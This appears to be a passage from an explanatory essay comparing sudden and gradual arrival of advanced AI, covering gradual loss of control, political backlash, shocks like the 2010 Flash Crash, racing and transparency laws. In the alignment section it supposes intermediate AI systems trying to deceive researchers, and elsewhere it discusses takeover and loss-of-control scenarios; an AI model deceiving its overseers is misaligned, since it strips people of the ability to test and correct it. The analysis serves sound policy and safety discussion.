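Even if AI developed gradually, it could still cause a sudden crisis, because people respond to what they expect and might act before AI had changed much. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden upheaval caused by the expectation of very powerful AI.

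Resistance would be most effective early. Strikes and tax revolts work only while employers need workers and governments need their taxes. If people waited until AI did most of the work, they could be just as angry but have far less influence. Acting early is difficult because a company or country that holds back alone may lose to those that do not. Jedlička gives reasons to expect conflict but does not estimate who would win. A backlash could also bring an authoritarian government to power.

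A long decline could also end abruptly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. A country might cope with a failed power grid today, but not after people had forgotten how to run the grid without AI. People would also have little time to respond to the critical event.

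### Continuous progress and alignment

Gradual progress has a clear advantage for alignment because it produces systems of intermediate ability, which may try to deceive people but do it badly. Researchers can catch them, test a remedy on the next version and try again. If ability jumped suddenly, the first serious attempt at deception might succeed.

But gradual arrival is safer only if someone runs the tests and stops development when the results are bad. Staff at OpenAI saw an early sign of this kind weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the company did not make use of it. Even if researchers aligned every system, people could still lose influence through the economic and political process described above.

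### Weaker AI could change the world first

Lizka argues in a forum post that weaker AI may transform the world before human-level AI arrives. Many plans assume that human-level AI will appear in a world much like today's, so if Lizka is right, much of the preparation now under way could be nearly worthless.

For example, a campaign group might spend years preparing to persuade a reluctant legislature to regulate AI. But if weaker systems had already caused mass unemployment or a serious cyberattack, the legislature might be eager to act but have no well-designed bill, and the group would have done better to write one. Similarly, safety researchers might need to know how to manage thousands of automated research projects rather than how to hire more people.

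Gradual arrival would give people more years to prepare, but it would also give their plans more time to become outdated. Plans made shortly before a sudden arrival would at least be used in the world they were designed for.

Weaker AI could also improve people's decisions, or help only those who get it first. A commenter on Lizka's post worried that an authoritarian-leaning government might secretly obtain AI that gave it superior strategic insight and use it to hold power permanently. Another replied that checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising the proposal, which favours defenders. But defenders would not have this advantage against a secret programme, because they could not see its proposals.

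### Whether a shock could help

Slow change may never give governments an obvious reason to act, but an accident can. In the 2010 Flash Crash, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Automated trading seems to have contributed. Regulators responded with new limits on trading, including circuit breakers that pause it automatically. The damage was visible but limited, and regulators already had authority over the markets.

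A shock can also lead governments to take too much power. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the growth of FBI surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a law whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The delay gave legislators a chance to narrow the rule, and a fast takeoff might not allow such a delay.

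The Hugging Face breach was a fairly small shock, and the American response was similarly modest. A larger accident might prompt a stronger response, but it would also do more harm.

The attention is useful only if it comes early enough. Suppose an accident frightened governments into completing the 42-month sequence of test, law and inspection described earlier in half the time. If the accident came three years before the point of no return, they would finish with 15 months left, but if it came only a year before, they would finish nine months too late. Likewise, if governments ignored ten years of gradual change until an accident in the last year, they would benefit no more than if they had had a single year of warning.

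A shock also comes too late if it is itself a takeover, or if people have already lost the means to respond. If machines had replaced police officers, for example, protesters could not hope that some officers would change sides. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend strengthening society's defences before an emergency, since governments that fail to do so may later feel forced into harsher and less effective measures.

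### Sudden and gradual arrival compared

| | Sudden arrival | Gradual arrival | Safer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | Few beforehand, though events may then be unmistakable | Many, but people may get used to them | Gradual, if people measure and act on them |
| Chances to correct errors | Possibly one or none | Many, if people can trace the harm to its cause | Gradual |
| Political attention | Intense but possibly too late | Weak unless an accident attracts it | Depends on when attention comes |
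| Time for rivals to race | Short, but the leader may become unstoppable | Years of pressure to neglect safety, but also years to negotiate | Unclear |
| Erosion of human roles | Little beforehand, possibly rapid afterwards | Steady, with few obvious moments to object | Neither |

Chances to correct errors help most when the harm is easy to trace. When a self-driving car crashes, people usually know which company built it. The developer Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo. The harms of social media are much harder to trace, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators have been slow to act while researchers still dispute the evidence. A gradual loss of human influence would probably resemble social media more than car crashes, so extra years might bring fewer corrections than they would for technical failures.

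The history of races in which competitors neglect safety is similarly mixed. American clothing factories, meatpackers and steamboat companies all neglected safety to compete, until regulation made unsafe practices costly. A gradual transition would give regulators time to do the same with AI companies. No regulator has the same authority over competing states, so a longer race could mean more years of pressure on them to neglect safety. But states would also have more time to build trust, which helped the successful teams in the Intelligence Rising games.

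A sudden arrival most clearly worsens three of the six mistakes discussed earlier: giving authority to untested AI, fixing rules in haste and overreacting. With more time, people can test or limit a decision before it becomes hard to reverse. A sudden arrival also makes it more likely that one group gains a decisive advantage, because its rivals have less chance to catch up. But a group could also gain such an advantage slowly, by buying up the companies, land and computers that everyone else depends on.

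The effect of gradual arrival on the risk of war is less certain. A sudden advance could frighten a rival into attacking, but states have also fought over slow shifts in power. The speed of arrival probably makes little difference to how possibly sentient AI is treated, since society could neglect its welfare for decades.

Competition would encourage companies and governments to replace people during a gradual transition and after a sudden one, so suddenness is not the main cause of the erosion of human roles. A gradual transition would also make each step easier to accept. Slower development would limit the erosion only if people used the time to protect their influence while employers and governments still needed them, and it would delay any cures that advanced AI might bring.

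Measures against these dangers, such as restricting advanced AI to a few organisations or spreading access to it, can conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a simple compromise would work, and favour measures that help in either case, such as greater transparency. One example would be a law requiring companies to report what their most advanced systems do internally. Such reports could give earlier warning of a fast takeoff and show how much work and authority were passing from people to AI.
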